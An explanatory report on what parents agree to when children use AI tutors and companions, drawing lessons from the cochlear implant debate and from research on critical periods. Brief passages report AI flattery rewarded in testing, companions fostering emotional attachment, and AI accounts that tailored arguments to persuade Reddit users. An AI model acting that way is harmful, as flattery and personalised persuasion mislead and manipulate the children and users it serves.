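# Consenting for children to AI tutors and companions that shape how they think

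## What is a parent agreeing to when a child uses an AI tutor or companion?

An AI tutor is an artificial intelligence system that teaches a child or helps with schoolwork. Some companies build tutors for the classroom, but a general chatbot also acts as a tutor when a child uses it for homework. An AI companion keeps up a personal relationship with its user over many conversations, and the term covers talking toys as well as apps. Most of these products run on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to reply fluently to almost anything a person types or says. Children took them up quickly after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. A young child cannot judge how such a system might affect their developing mind, so the choice usually falls to a parent or a school, though quite often nobody makes it.

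### The systems and who uses them

ChatGPT is the most common homework chatbot. A child types in a question and gets a hint, a full solution or a finished essay, depending on the request. Tutors that schools supply tend to limit the help they give. Khanmigo, from the education non-profit Khan Academy, is a well-known American example. When a pupil asks for the answer to an algebra problem, it is designed to reply with a question about the next step.

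*Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes companions as digital characters that form emotional attachments and simulate relationships, including romantic ones. Its example is Character.ai, where users shape a character's personality and can talk to characters that other users have published. Talking toys bring the same idea to much younger children. Grem, a plush toy, sends a child's speech over the internet to a chatbot and speaks the reply aloud. It is one of three toys that the American non-profit Common Sense Media tested for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026).

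Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) has the fullest recent figures by age, from a polling firm's survey of 1,204 American children in March 2026.

| | Ages 9–12 | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has used any AI | 81% | 89% | 92% |
| Has used a chatbot | 58% | 71% | 77% |
| Has used a learning tool such as Khanmigo | 31% | 41% | 47% |
| AI users who use it for schoolwork every day | 12% | 24% | 30% |
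| AI users who have discussed feelings or personal problems with it | 29% | 39% | 48% |

The top row slightly overstates AI use because it includes children who have only read the automatic summary above a list of search results. The chatbot row is a better guide. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports a later survey that asked only about free time. It found that 36% of nine-year-olds, 55% of eleven-year-olds and 73% of thirteen-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13.

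For children under nine, pollsters ask the parents, and the figures are less complete. THE Journal's *Research* (2025) reported that 29% of parents with a child of eight or younger said the child had used AI for school-related learning. The best available figure on AI toys comes from a December 2025 poll of 1,004 parents of children up to eight, reported in CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026), in which 49% had bought an AI toy or were considering one. Because that figure combines the two groups, it shows interest but not how many homes have such a toy.

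Use outside the United States looks broadly similar. Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) reports that 56% of children aged 8 to 17 in Britain use AI, including 66% of those aged 16 and 17. LSE's *AI is already a major part of childhood for European children* (2026) reports that about seven in ten use it, based on a survey of more than 25,000 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 European countries. Many of these children never decided to use AI, because it was added to apps they already had. One Serbian teenager, for example, first met a chatbot after a Snapchat update and did not know who was answering.

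Figures for companionship are much harder to interpret. In 2025, 72% of American teenagers said they had interacted with an AI companion and 13% said they did so daily, according to the California School Boards Association's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*. Yet when McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed a national sample for the Pew Research Center that autumn, in *How Teens Use and View AI*, only 12% had gone to a chatbot for emotional support or advice. Ofcom's figure for British children who have used AI as a friend or someone to talk to is 11%. But in a 2026 survey of 5,500 American students by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or in moments of stress, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). Use was growing over this period, but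 differences in the questions' wording must explain much of the gap. A 17-year-old told NPR that she asks a chatbot to put her tasks in order when she feels overwhelmed. She would presumably count in the JED total and might well answer no to Pew. It seems safe to say that something over a tenth of teenagers turn to a chatbot for comfort and that a good many more have told one something personal.

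The same program often serves as both tutor and companion. Another of NPR's interviewees, a 15-year-old in Texas, practises sample test questions with chatbots, and before a chemistry test he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. This makes it hard to say what a parent has agreed to. Of the parents in the Pew survey, 58% were comfortable with their teenager using a chatbot for schoolwork and 18% with using one for emotional support, but a general chatbot has no setting that allows one and blocks the other. Many parents also lack basic facts about their child's use. McClain and colleagues found that 64% of teenagers used chatbots while 51% of parents believed that theirs did, and 42% of parents had never discussed the subject with their child.

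### How a system can shape a child

The most direct effect is on what the child practises. A teacher sets a ten-year-old twenty fraction problems so that the child practises working them out. A child who gets the solutions from a chatbot hands in the same sheet but has practised asking for solutions instead. This is outsourcing, which means letting the AI do the mental work that an exercise was meant to make the child do. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (August 2026) reported that 70% of American teenagers use AI for schoolwork and that nearly two-thirds of those do so in ways that offload critical thinking.

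It is hard for a child to notice when an AI is doing their thinking for them. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford review of research on AI in schools, cites the psychological idea of desirable difficulties, which are challenges during practice that improve long-term memory even though they feel less effective and lower scores that day. Both child and parent can therefore mistake an easier session for a better one. The same reasoning supports using a good tutor, which gives a hint just when the child is stuck and fewer hints as the child improves, so that the child keeps doing work that would otherwise be too hard. In early trials, pupils do better while they have the tool, but results are mixed when they work without it.

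Feedback from an AI can also shape how children think, because they learn what counts as a good answer, or a reasonable complaint about a friend, partly from how others react. In *Beyond algorithms*, written for UNICEF's research office, Vosloo and Aptel (2025) note that people who test new models tend to rate flattering ones higher, which rewards developers for flattery. They worry that constant affirmation could hold back children's critical thinking and resilience. This is a reasonable conjecture, but they present no experiment on children to support it.

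Many of these systems also store past conversations and use them later. This is useful in a tutor, which can return to last week's mistake. In a companion, stored details such as the child's name and fears make the exchange feel like a friendship, and may also increase the companion's influence. Vosloo and Aptel describe an unauthorised University of Zurich experiment on the discussion site Reddit, in which AI accounts that tailored their arguments to each person's profile were three to six times as persuasive as human commenters. The experiment did not involve children, and debates on a forum are very different from a child's private conversations with a companion, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

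Finally, a parent is agreeing to the time a child spends with the AI. Children who had used AI on the day before the Youth AI Safety Institute's survey had spent about an hour with it. How much that matters depends on what the hour replaced. An hour less of YouTube is probably a small loss, but an hour less with siblings or a grandparent could be a larger one, particularly for a child who is still learning to talk. Usage surveys do not usually record what the AI replaced. In Common Sense Media's poll on toys, 63% of parents expected AI toys to affect traditional play.

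### Consent, permission and assent

Medical ethicists distinguish consent, parental permission and assent, which people treat as the same thing in everyday speech. Consent is a person's own informed and voluntary agreement to something done to them, so a parent cannot give it for a child. A parent instead gives permission, which is an authorisation on the child's behalf. Assent is the agreement of a child who cannot yet legally consent. It does not replace parental permission, but it matters, as does a child's refusal.

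Yu and colleagues collected chat logs from Character.ai users aged 13 to 21, and obtained parental permission and the young people's assent before reading them. The users had needed less permission to have the conversations in the first place, because US federal privacy law doesn't require parental permission for a 13-year-old to open an account.

The main American rule for younger children is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires an online service to notify a parent and obtain "verifiable parental consent" before it collects personal information from a child under 13. In the terms above, this is parental permission for data collection. *Generation AI starts early* (2026), a guide from the American think tank Brookings, says enforcement has been uneven. Parents may also never be asked for permission. A ten-year-old can use ChatGPT without signing up, and 47%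 of the nine-to-twelve-year-olds who use AI do so on a school device.

Suppose the law works as intended, and a mother setting up a talking toy reads the whole notice before she agrees. She learns that the company will record her son's voice, and perhaps who else will receive the recordings. She still doesn't know whether he will come to believe that the toy cares about him, or whether he will play less with his sister. Common Sense Media's poll suggests that many parents think they are buying a learning aid rather than a companion. In the *AI Risk Assessment*, 70% of parents rated help with learning as extremely or very important in an AI toy, and 56% explicitly did not want a companion. Yet the toys share design features that create emotional attachment in young children, according to Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026).

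Permission that covered a child's development would be more like consent to an operation. The parent would hear about the expected benefit, the known risks, the alternatives, what would be hard to reverse and what nobody yet knows. COPPA requires none of this, although some newer chatbot laws cover more than data.

### Standards for deciding on a child's behalf

Even a fully informed parent needs some idea of what makes a choice good for a child, and outsiders need some idea of when to interfere. Two of the standards that recur in ethics and law address these questions. Under the best-interests standard, whoever decides for a child should choose what is best for that child. Under the harm threshold, outsiders such as courts and doctors may override parents only when the parents' choice puts the child at significant risk of serious harm. Many choices fall between the two. A father who buys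 a talking toy when a picture book would have done his daughter more good has arguably fallen short of her best interests, but he is nowhere near the harm threshold.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed that children have a right to an open future, meaning that some choices must stay available until the child is old enough to make them. This right could be a reason against a decision that does no visible harm now.

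All three standards require the person deciding to make a prediction, and there is little evidence about AI on which to base one. Fesler and colleagues searched a repository that held 818 papers in October 2025 and found 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect. Fourteen of those studied students, seven in universities and seven with high-school pupils, none of them in American schools. A parent deciding for a nine-year-old would therefore have found no strong trial there on children of that age. The review will have missed some work, because it left out older, rule-based tutoring programs and its repository consists mostly of preprints. Brookings cites a formal statement by researchers that there is not enough evidence to determine how AI companions affect babies and toddlers.

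The parent, then, is choosing for the child on thin evidence. Waiting for better evidence also has a downside, because the child grows up in the meantime. Vosloo and Aptel write, "With childhood, there is no second chance." They mean it as a warning about harm, but it also applies to a child who goes without a good tutor.

Parents of deaf children have faced a decision with some of these features for decades. A cochlear implant is an electronic device, placed partly in the inner ear by a surgeon, that turns sound into electrical signals for the hearing nerve. Parents often have to decide while the child is too young to be asked, and some members of the Deaf community (the capital letter refers to a signing culture rather than to hearing loss) have objected to parents choosing it. Much of the urgency comes from how the brain develops. During a critical period, a brain function needs a certain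 experience to form normally, while during a sensitive period experience has an unusually strong effect but later learning remains possible. Whether a parent can safely wait to make a choice about AI, or later undo it, depends partly on whether the skills involved have either kind of period. Consent law is also relevant because judges and legislators have long had to settle how far a parent's permission reaches and at what age a child's own answer begins to count.

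## What was the cochlear implant debate about, and what can it teach?

Giving cochlear implants to babies born deaf has caused much more argument than giving them to adults who go deaf, largely because babies, unlike those adults, have no language yet and cannot decide whether to have the surgery. Surgeons, Deaf adults, hearing parents and philosophers have disagreed since the 1980s about who should choose for such a child and what the child might lose as a result.

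### What an implant does and how well it works

A hearing aid makes sounds louder, while a cochlear implant bypasses the damaged part of the ear. The child wears a processor that turns sound from a microphone into a coded signal. A coil held against the scalp by a magnet sends the signal through the skin to the implant. Electrodes in the cochlea (the spiral part of the inner ear) then stimulate the hearing nerve in a matching pattern. The child still has to learn what these patterns mean. *Fierce Debate Over Sign-Language Use by Some Deaf Students* (Samuels, 2017) explains that an implant does not work immediately, as glasses do, and that children need continuing speech and listening therapy to get the most out of it.

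Surgeons now give children cochlear implants much earlier than they used to. American regulators have allowed implants in children since 1990, according to the manufacturer Cochlear. By 2017 the minimum age was 12 months, and Cochlear later obtained approval for its device from nine months. In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration lowered the age to seven months for implants from the Austrian company MED-EL. To qualify, a baby that young must have profound hearing loss in both ears and benefit too little from hearing aids.

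The data behind that decision use a modest definition of success. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025) covers 36 children whom researchers followed from before surgery and 92 whose hospital records they examined afterwards. Another 117 children in those records had no usable result. About a year after the implant was switched on, 81% of the 36 and 88% of the 92 had met the goal. For most of them, the goal was a score on a questionnaire about listening skills, typically the score an average hearing child reaches at 12 months. A baby who reaches it is doing well, but the score cannot show whether the child will speak fluently at school age.

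The same document reports the surgical risks. Nine of 38 children (24%) had a complication linked to the device or the operation, and surgeons had to replace the implant in two of them. Among the 209 children in the records, 6% had a serious complication. The most common problems in this group included leaks of the fluid that surrounds the brain, almost always in children with malformed inner ears. Surgery can also destroy a child's remaining natural hearing, so removing the implant may not restore the hearing the child had before.

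Hall, Hall and Caselli (2019), in *Deaf children need language, not (just) speech*, describe spoken-language outcomes after implantation as highly variable and unpredictable. Grace Kowal, whom Samuels interviewed at 15, received her implant at 11 months and matched or outdid her hearing classmates in speech and reading. Other school-age children with implants still need lip-reading or signing to hold a conversation.

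### Disability or culture

Doctors who recommended early implants saw deafness as a medical condition and the implant as a partial treatment. Balkany, Hodges and Goodman, who defended the practice in a medical journal in 1996, described its purpose as restoring normal species functioning, meaning the capacities of a typical human being. On this view, a child who could hear but does not is missing something, whatever anyone thinks of Deaf people's way of life. Most hearing people probably share this view without having thought about it.

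Many Deaf people did not accept that deafness needed treatment. Sparrow (2005), a hearing Australian philosopher, describes their protests through the 1980s and early 1990s in *Defending Deaf Culture*. They objected particularly to adults choosing the implant for young children. They pointed out that signed languages have their own vocabulary and grammar, and that Deaf people have their own schools, clubs and sporting competitions. Some said they would refuse hearing if offered it. Sparrow also argues that much of the disadvantage deaf people face comes from how hearing people have arranged society. If everybody learned to sign, for example, a deaf person could talk to anyone in the street.

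The best-known academic statement of the Deaf position is a 1997 article on the ethics of implant surgery by Harlan Lane and Michael Grodin. Sparrow draws on it for the claim that Deaf people are a cultural minority and that deaf children have a birthright to membership. He also takes from it the more practical warning that most people who receive an implant remain deaf to some extent. If parents and teachers give up signing in favor of the implant and it works less well than hoped, the child may not be fluent in any language or belong fully to either the hearing or the Deaf community. Sparrow calls this being trapped "between cultures". This objection doesn't depend on any view about the value of Deaf culture.

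Sparrow, in *Implants and ethnocide*, uses a thought experiment to separate the cultural objection from the practical one. He imagines a linguistic minority whose members were once imprisoned for using their own language and who are still poorer than their neighbours. Officials offer every young child in the community a Babel fish, a creature from Douglas Adams's novels that lets anyone who puts it in their ear understand every language. The children do better at school and at work, and no single family has a reason to refuse. But the children grow up to use the majority's language and raise their own children in it, and within two generations few people speak the old one. Sparrow thinks members of that community could reasonably see the policy as an attack on them, even though nobody has harmed an individual child.

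Sparrow acknowledges three ways the story departs from the facts. Implants work far less well than the fish, which strengthens the case against them for now, though this argument will weaken as the devices improve. Unlike speaking a minority language, deafness is also arguably a fault in an organ. Sparrow replies that calling something a dysfunction doesn't settle whether to correct it, if people with the condition live well and value what comes with it. His third reservation, about the children's parents, weakens the analogy most.

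### Why it matters that most of the parents can hear

About 90% of deaf children have hearing parents, and Hall and colleagues estimate that 95% are born into homes that use only spoken language. In nearly every other culture, parents pass their language on to their children, but a deaf child in a hearing home usually meets Deaf culture through a school or a club. Hearing parents who choose an implant are therefore trying to bring their child into their own culture. In the Babel fish story, outsiders draw children away from their parents' culture, so the analogy fits properly only when the parents are also Deaf.

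The philosopher Levy bases his reply to Sparrow, *Must Publicly Funded Research Be Culturally Neutral?* (2007), on this fact. He argues that parents have the strongest claim to decide which culture their child grows up in, and that hearing parents can reasonably fear some estrangement from a child who joins another. Withholding implants to preserve Deaf culture would mostly burden deaf children of hearing parents, who are not yet members of that culture and owe it no more than anyone else does. Levy thinks the child's right to an open future limits parental choice, and that deafness narrows that future too much for Deaf parents to choose it for their child. He writes that the disappearance of Deaf culture would be "in some ways sad, but it will not be tragic", because the children could expect wider choices elsewhere.

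Levy's explanation for why so many deaf children have hearing parents is mistaken. He writes that only a tenth of deafness is inherited, but the FDA says that genetic mutations cause about half of congenital hearing loss. Two hearing parents can have a deaf child if each carries one faulty copy of the same gene. This mistake doesn't affect his argument, which requires only that the parents be hearing.

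Sparrow accepts much of this reasoning. Once a perfect "bionic ear" existed, he would let hearing parents use it and let Deaf parents refuse it. Whether the Deaf parents would be wronging their child depends on how one values options. If the number of ways of life a child can choose from is what matters, the larger hearing society clearly offers more. If options have value only from within some way of life, Deaf parents can sincerely judge that their own community offers better ones. Sparrow still objects to government funding for the research, because a state that is supposed to be neutral between cultures would be paying for the means of ending one. Levy answers that if parents' right to pass on their culture is that important, the state needs a very good reason to deny hearing parents the means of exercising it.

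Levy seems to have the stronger argument about who should bear the burden. But his case assumes that the implant brings the child into the parents' world. When it doesn't, honoring the hearing parents' claim has done the child little good, and how the child fares then depends on whether anyone taught them to sign.

### The advice not to sign

For decades many professionals have advised hearing parents of deaf children to concentrate on speech and avoid signing. *Language acquisition for deaf children*, a 2012 paper, calls the result an "either - or" dilemma. One argument for the advice is that a child who can already ask for a drink by signing has less reason to struggle with unfamiliar sounds. Another is the "visual takeover" hypothesis, which holds that when a deaf child signs, brain areas that would normally process sound turn to vision and become less able to process speech. *An approach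 designed to fail deaf children and their parents* (2024) presents evidence against this hypothesis, including a 2020 study in which more such reorganisation was associated with better speech perception.

The advice can do serious harm because children need a first language early. A hearing child gets one without anybody trying, and usually masters it by about five. Hall and colleagues use the term language deprivation for what happens to a child who lacks fully accessible language in those years, and they link it to later problems with thinking, schoolwork and emotional development. Hall (2017), a psychologist and co-author of the 2019 paper, argues that any first language, spoken or signed, has to be acquired within the same limited window. If so, a family that spends that window waiting to see whether speech develops may be late in starting to sign too. Peter Hauser, a deaf neuropsychologist,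 told Samuels that professionals often turn to signing only after the window has passed.

Few hearing families guard against this risk by using sign language. *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills* cites a 2009–10 survey in which 5.8% of hearing parents in the United States reported using American Sign Language (ASL).

Advocates of speech alone most often cite a 2017 study in *Pediatrics* by Ann Geers and colleagues. The researchers followed 97 American children who received implants in the early 2000s and had them switched on at about 21 months on average. They grouped the children by whether the parents reported no signing, signing only in the early period, or signing that continued for three years or more. According to a summary on the website of Gallaudet University, an American university for deaf students, over 70% of the children without signing reached age-appropriate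 spoken language, against 39% of those with the longest exposure. Listeners could understand 70% of the speech of children who had not signed and 51% of the speech of those who had. The researchers concluded that signing at home had brought no advantage before or after the operation.

Critics replied within weeks. Their most important objection is that causation may run the other way, since parents whose child is not picking up speech have more reason to start or continue signing. Martin, Napoli and Smith noted in a letter to the same journal that the children who kept signing had much weaker hearing at the outset. The analysis also left out 40 eligible children for lack of follow-up, some of whom may have been doing badly with the implant.

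The definition of signing was also loose. Caselli, Hall and Lillo-Martin (2017) objected in a letter that Geers had grouped ASL with systems that represent English words by hand. Children counted as exposed to signing if their parents estimated that it was used at least a tenth of the time, and nobody tested whether any child had actually learned ASL. The study is therefore little help in understanding children who grow up with fluent signing. Hall and colleagues add that even in the group that did best, 49% scored below the 16th percentile in English in the early school years, compared with 16% of children in general. By the ages of 9 to 11 that group's scores no longer differed significantly from the norm, but Hall and colleagues do not think a decade without full command of any language is a good outcome.

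Geers answered that she had meant to study what parents really do. She told Samuels that sign-language advocates had claimed any signing helps, but "it just didn't come out that way in practice." She has a point, because most hearing parents start with no ASL and can't learn from research on fluent signers what their own halting signing will achieve. Carol Katarsky, one of the parents Samuels interviewed, had struggled to learn ASL and was relieved by the findings. Her son stopped signing within months of receiving his implants.

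Other studies are small and disagree. *Impact of ASL Exposure on Spoken Phonemic Discrimination in Adult CI Users* (2024) describes one in which 40 implanted children from speech-only families perceived speech better after a year than 17 who also signed. In another, 32 children who used both speech and sign and 40 who used only speech improved at the same rate in understanding language. *Cochlear implantation (CI) for prelingual deafness* (2014) compares five implanted children of signing parents with 20 hearing, English-fluent children of deaf parents. The two groups performed indistinguishably on the speech and language skills tested, but five children is a very small sample, and their parents had signed all their lives.

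More recent work looks at hearing parents who learn to sign. Delcenserie, Genesee and Champoux report in *Exposure to sign language prior and after cochlear implantation* that early signing by parents who were not native signers improved implanted children's language and cognitive skills. *Language and Cognitive Development in Bimodal Bilingual Deaf Children in Hearing Families* (2025) cites a study in which deaf children with hearing parents had ASL vocabulary scores as good as the control group's if they were exposed to ASL by six months of age. Self-selection makes these results hard to interpret too, because parents who learn a new language in their baby's first six months are probably unusual in other ways.

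Signing has not been shown to damage speech, and the argument for it doesn't depend on its improving speech. Signing gives a child a language even if the implant disappoints, when the child might otherwise have none. The main drawback is the time and effort it takes parents, which is a much smaller loss than a childhood without a first language.

### The Artinian family and the change in opinion

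The 2000 documentary *Sound and Fury* brought the dispute to a wider public. It followed Heather Artinian, a young girl who had Deaf parents and used ASL as her first language. She asked for an implant because she wanted to hear and speak. Her parents visited an implant centre and a school that taught through speech, and they met people with implants. Her hearing grandparents strongly supported the idea. Her parents worried that an implant would distance her from them and from Deaf culture, and decided against it. They moved to Maryland so that she could attend a well-regarded school for the deaf.

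Among Deaf friends there, Heather came to feel that she did not need an implant. Then the family returned to New York, where few people around her signed. She also learned that her father had missed a promotion because he was deaf. She asked for an implant again and received her first in September 2002, aged nine. After intensive speech therapy, she moved to a mainstream school as its only deaf pupil, and she later graduated from Georgetown University and Harvard Law School. Her mother and brothers also got implants.

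A single, unusually successful case cannot show that waiting is safe. Heather could wait until nine partly because she already had a full language at home, which most deaf children of hearing parents lack. Her wishes also changed twice, each time after a move. A child's assent can be sincere and still depend heavily on the community the child lives in.

Deaf organisations became less opposed to childhood implants over the same years. The National Association of the Deaf in the US strongly criticised them in a 1993 statement. Its 2000 revision dropped the criticisms and urged parents to make an informed choice after hearing from deaf people as well as doctors. By 2012, according to *Language acquisition for deaf children*, 80% of children born deaf in the developed world were receiving implants. Sparrow thinks parents settled the matter in practice, as one family after another chose implants.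 Deaf institutions then had to welcome implanted children or lose touch with most deaf children. Much of the debate has since shifted from whether deaf children should get implants to whether those who do should also learn to sign.

Gene therapy has reopened the older question. In April 2026 the FDA approved Otarmeni, made by the American company Regeneron, as the first treatment for an inherited form of deafness. Children with two faulty copies of the OTOF gene cannot make a protein the ear needs to pass on sound signals, so a surgeon infuses a working copy of the gene into the cochlea. In a trial of 24 patients aged 10 months to 16 years, hearing improved in 80% of the 20 whom researchers could assess. With longer follow-up, 42% reached normal hearing and could hear whispers, according to the University of Washington's *FDA Approves First and Only Gene Therapy for Genetic Hearing Loss*.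 Regeneron supplies the treatment free in the United States. WVBO-FM's *Children’s Wisconsin first in nation to provide gene therapy* (2026) reported that by August a hospital in Wisconsin had given it to two children, the first outside a trial.

The treatment helps only a small minority so far, because OTOF accounts for 2% to 8% of inherited deafness that occurs without other symptoms. A French company, Sensorion, gave up its own OTOF therapy in June, citing competition from Regeneron (Jensen, 2026, *Sensorion, citing Regeneron competition, shifts focus to a different hearing loss therapy*). It now has permission for a trial targeting another gene, GJB2, and hopes to treat the first patient in early 2027 (The Hearing Review, 2026, *Sensorion Receives French Regulatory Approval to Initiate HearConnex Gene Therapy Trial*).

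For children who can have it, Sparrow's bionic ear is no longer very far-fetched. Otarmeni is approved only for ears that have never had an implant, so an earlier choice can close off a later one. Parents who chose implants in both ears for a baby with OTOF deafness in 2024 made a sensible decision given what they knew, but it now excludes their child from the newer treatment. The FDA's approval is provisional, and Regeneron may still have to show that the hearing lasts and helps children learn to speak.

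### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

A parent deciding about AI faces some of the same difficulties. In both cases somebody else decides for the child and delay has consequences, although the evidence for a deadline is far stronger for learning a first language than for anything AI is known to affect. The parent also judges from within their own way of life. Hearing parents tend to value speech very highly because they live by it, and a parent who did well at school may likewise judge an AI tutor mainly by its effect on grades.

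Advice on both cochlear implants and AI tutors comes with a slant, though in medicine it was seldom crude. Nancy Young, who led the trial behind the seven-month approval, said in the manufacturer's announcement (MED-EL, 2025) that early hearing is critical to spoken language, which is true but incomplete. Five of the trial's 41 investigators had disclosed significant payments, but the FDA found no reason to doubt the data. The more important bias was that specialists measured hearing and spoken English, so a child's progress in signing would not have counted. Advice on AI tutors probably comes mostly from the companies that sell them and the schools that adopt them, which have their own convenient measures, such as completed exercises or time spent on the product. A parent can usefully ask what the adviser's measures would miss.

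The dispute over Geers's study is also relevant to research on AI. Children who struggled with speech were more likely to sign, so signing looked harmful. Similarly, lonely children may be more likely to seek out an AI companion, and pupils who are falling behind may rely on a chatbot for homework. If a survey finds that heavy users are lonelier or weaker at maths, AI may not be the cause. A survey could also find the opposite because keen pupils took up the tool first.

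The comparison between cochlear implants and AI is weakest on how the technology changes a child's experience. An implant gives sound to a child who had little or none, while a hearing toddler with a talking toy already has people to talk to, and the toy may take up time the child would have spent with them. But the worst harm from implants also came from displacement, when families dropped signing, the one language their child could take in fully, to make room for speech. And an AI tutor can sometimes supply what is missing, for instance to a pupil whose school has no physics teacher. So it makes sense to ask what the AI would add for each child and what it would displace. For deaf children, the safest choice has been to add the implant and keep signing, and most parents considering an AI tutor can also add it without giving up what their child already has.

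Children are also screened before implant surgery, but not before using AI. Before a baby can receive a MED-EL implant, specialists must confirm the hearing loss with more than one kind of test, and the company strongly recommends trying hearing aids for one to three months first. Surgeons must refuse a patient with unrealistic expectations. A child can start using a chatbot on a school laptop within a minute, without any adult making a decision. But stopping requires no operation, so parents can experiment with AI in a way they cannot with an implant.

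Parents deciding about AI also have no one to consult like the Deaf adults in the implant debate. Deaf adults could describe a life that hearing parents had trouble imagining, though doctors often overlooked them. The first children to receive approved implants are now well into adulthood and can describe their experience too. For AI, the closest equivalents are teenagers, and many parents have never talked to theirs about chatbots. Someone who was 13 when ChatGPT appeared is about 17 now, and no one has yet grown from infancy to adulthood with such a system.

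## When does the timing of an experience decide how a child's mind develops?

Doctors urge the parents of a deaf baby to decide quickly because neuroscientists have found that the timing of experience matters in brain development, at first by blocking animals' senses at different ages. In 2025 and 2026, many people who worry about children and AI also began to talk about windows that close. Whether this idea fits depends on which abilities have such a window and how much experience a child has to miss before it affects their development.

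### The kitten experiments

In the early 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, physiologists at Harvard, sewed one eyelid shut in newborn kittens and reopened it months later. The kittens saw very badly with that eye and moved clumsily when they had to rely on it. Hubel and Wiesel then recorded from single neurons in the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the brain's outer layer. In an ordinary cat most of these neurons respond to both eyes. After at least a month of closure, over 98% of the recorded neurons did not respond to the eye that had been shut, according to *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation*.

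*Treatment of amblyopia in the adult* summarises later experiments that measured when the effect occurs. A kitten becomes vulnerable quite suddenly near the start of its fourth week, is most vulnerable between the sixth and eighth weeks, and is safe after the third month. Closing an adult cat's eye had no detectable effect.

Closing both eyes from birth disrupted the brain's wiring less than closing one, and more than half of the neurons still responded to both eyes. Hubel and Wiesel concluded that the eyes compete, and that signals from the open eye had taken over neurons the two would normally share. Eye doctors use the same principle when they cover a young child's good eye for some hours a day so that the weak one can recover.

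### What opens the window and what closes it

Most neuroscientists explain the window by the balance between neurons that excite their neighbours and neurons that inhibit them. *Glial regulation of critical period plasticity* (Starkey, Horstick and Ackerman, 2023) sets out the usual account, in which inhibition matures late. The most important cells are parvalbumin cells, fast-firing inhibitory neurons named after a protein they contain, and the window opens as they mature. Researchers can delay the window permanently by deleting an enzyme that mice need to make GABA, the brain's main inhibitory chemical. They can open it early by giving young animals benzodiazepines, Valium-type drugs that strengthen GABA's effect.

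While the window is open, connections from the more active eye grow stronger, and immune cells in the brain help clear away the weak ones. Several changes then limit further rewiring. A mesh of proteins and sugars called a perineuronal net forms around the parvalbumin cells and holds their connections in place. Myelin, the fatty insulation on nerve fibres, carries molecules that hinder rewiring. Experience partly determines the timing. *The Role of Perineuronal Nets in Physiology and Disease* notes that the nets do not form in the visual cortex of animals raised in complete darkness.

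Researchers have released these brakes in adult animals. An enzyme that breaks up the nets made the visual cortex of adult rats sensitive to eye closure again. Transplanting immature support cells into the visual cortex of adult cats had the same effect, as did transplanting immature inhibitory neurons into adult mice. In the mice, a new window opened about 34 days after the transplant, when the new cells had reached the age at which a mouse's own cells are thought to open it. Doctors can't offer this to children, and removing the nets might do harm because they also protect neurons from chemical damage. Still, the experiments suggest that the adult brain keeps some ability to rewire, which the closing of the window holds back.

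In people, the nets start to form at about age two and reach adult levels at about eight, according to *Adrenarche as a regulator of sensitivity to early adversity*. Those ages roughly match the ages at which it becomes too late for a cochlear implant to work well, but the match doesn't show that the nets are the reason.

Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025), in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, dispute the idea that a critical period has a distinct beginning. They argue that the visual cortex learns from the moment the eyes open and that the standard measure hid this. Researchers had scored neurons by which eye drove them more strongly. In the first week, closing the stronger eye also held back responses to the weaker one, so the score barely changed and the closure looked harmless. They also argue that maturing inhibitory cells consolidate changes that vision has already made, and that only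 its end defines a critical period.

Their view of where rapid learning ends matters more for parents. They write that every area of the cortex can learn rapidly from experience, and that the primary sensory areas are unusual because parts of them stop doing so. They think this is useful because areas that handle more complex things need a stable signal to build on. If they are right, firm deadlines should be common in basic seeing and hearing and rare in reasoning.

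Dehorter and Del Pino (2020) acknowledge in *Shifting Developmental Trajectories During Critical Periods of Brain Formation* that researchers have not agreed on where to draw the line between critical and sensitive periods. Nobody can repeat the kitten experiment on humans, so it is often hard to tell whether a result in humans reflects a critical period or a sensitive one.

### What implanted children's brain responses show

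Something close to that experiment happens, unplanned, when a child is born deaf and receives an implant years later. Researchers follow these children by measuring P1, a brain wave that electrodes on the scalp pick up shortly after a sound. The delay between the sound and the wave shortens as the hearing pathways mature. *Early Auditory Stimulation, Not Device Type* (Tumuklu and Gunsoy, 2026) gives the delay as about 300 milliseconds at birth, 125 at three years and 60 in adulthood.

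*Cross-Modal Re-Organization in Clinical Populations with Hearing Loss* (Sharma and Glick, 2016) summarises the best-known results, from 245 children born deaf. Those implanted before age 3.5 had P1 delays in the normal range for their age, and a follow-up found that they reached that range within six to eight months of use. About half of those implanted between 3.5 and 7 were in that range. Children implanted after 7 were outside it, and in the follow-up late-implanted children never reached it, even after years with the device.

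Nobody assigned these children to early or late surgery, and families who obtained it early may also have had an earlier diagnosis and more therapy. It is also possible that deafness only delays the start of development. In an older study described in *Cortical Auditory Evoked Potentials in Children with a Hearing Loss*, P1 matured at the normal speed after implantation but lagged by roughly the time the child had been deaf. However, those children received their implants between 18 months and six years of age, so the study could not have detected a window that closes at about seven.

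Smaller recent studies make the age limits less clear. Jeon, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of development on cortical auditory evoked potentials*, found that children implanted before age 3.5 developed much as hearing children do, although background noise disturbed their responses more. Karatas and Durucu (2026), in *Speech-Evoked Cortical Auditory Potentials as Biomarkers of Auditory Maturation in Children*, compared 40 implanted children, on average 29 months old at surgery, with 30 hearing children. The implanted children responded later than the hearing children to two of three speech sounds (145 milliseconds against 103 for "m"), but the delay tended to be shorter the longer they had used the implant.

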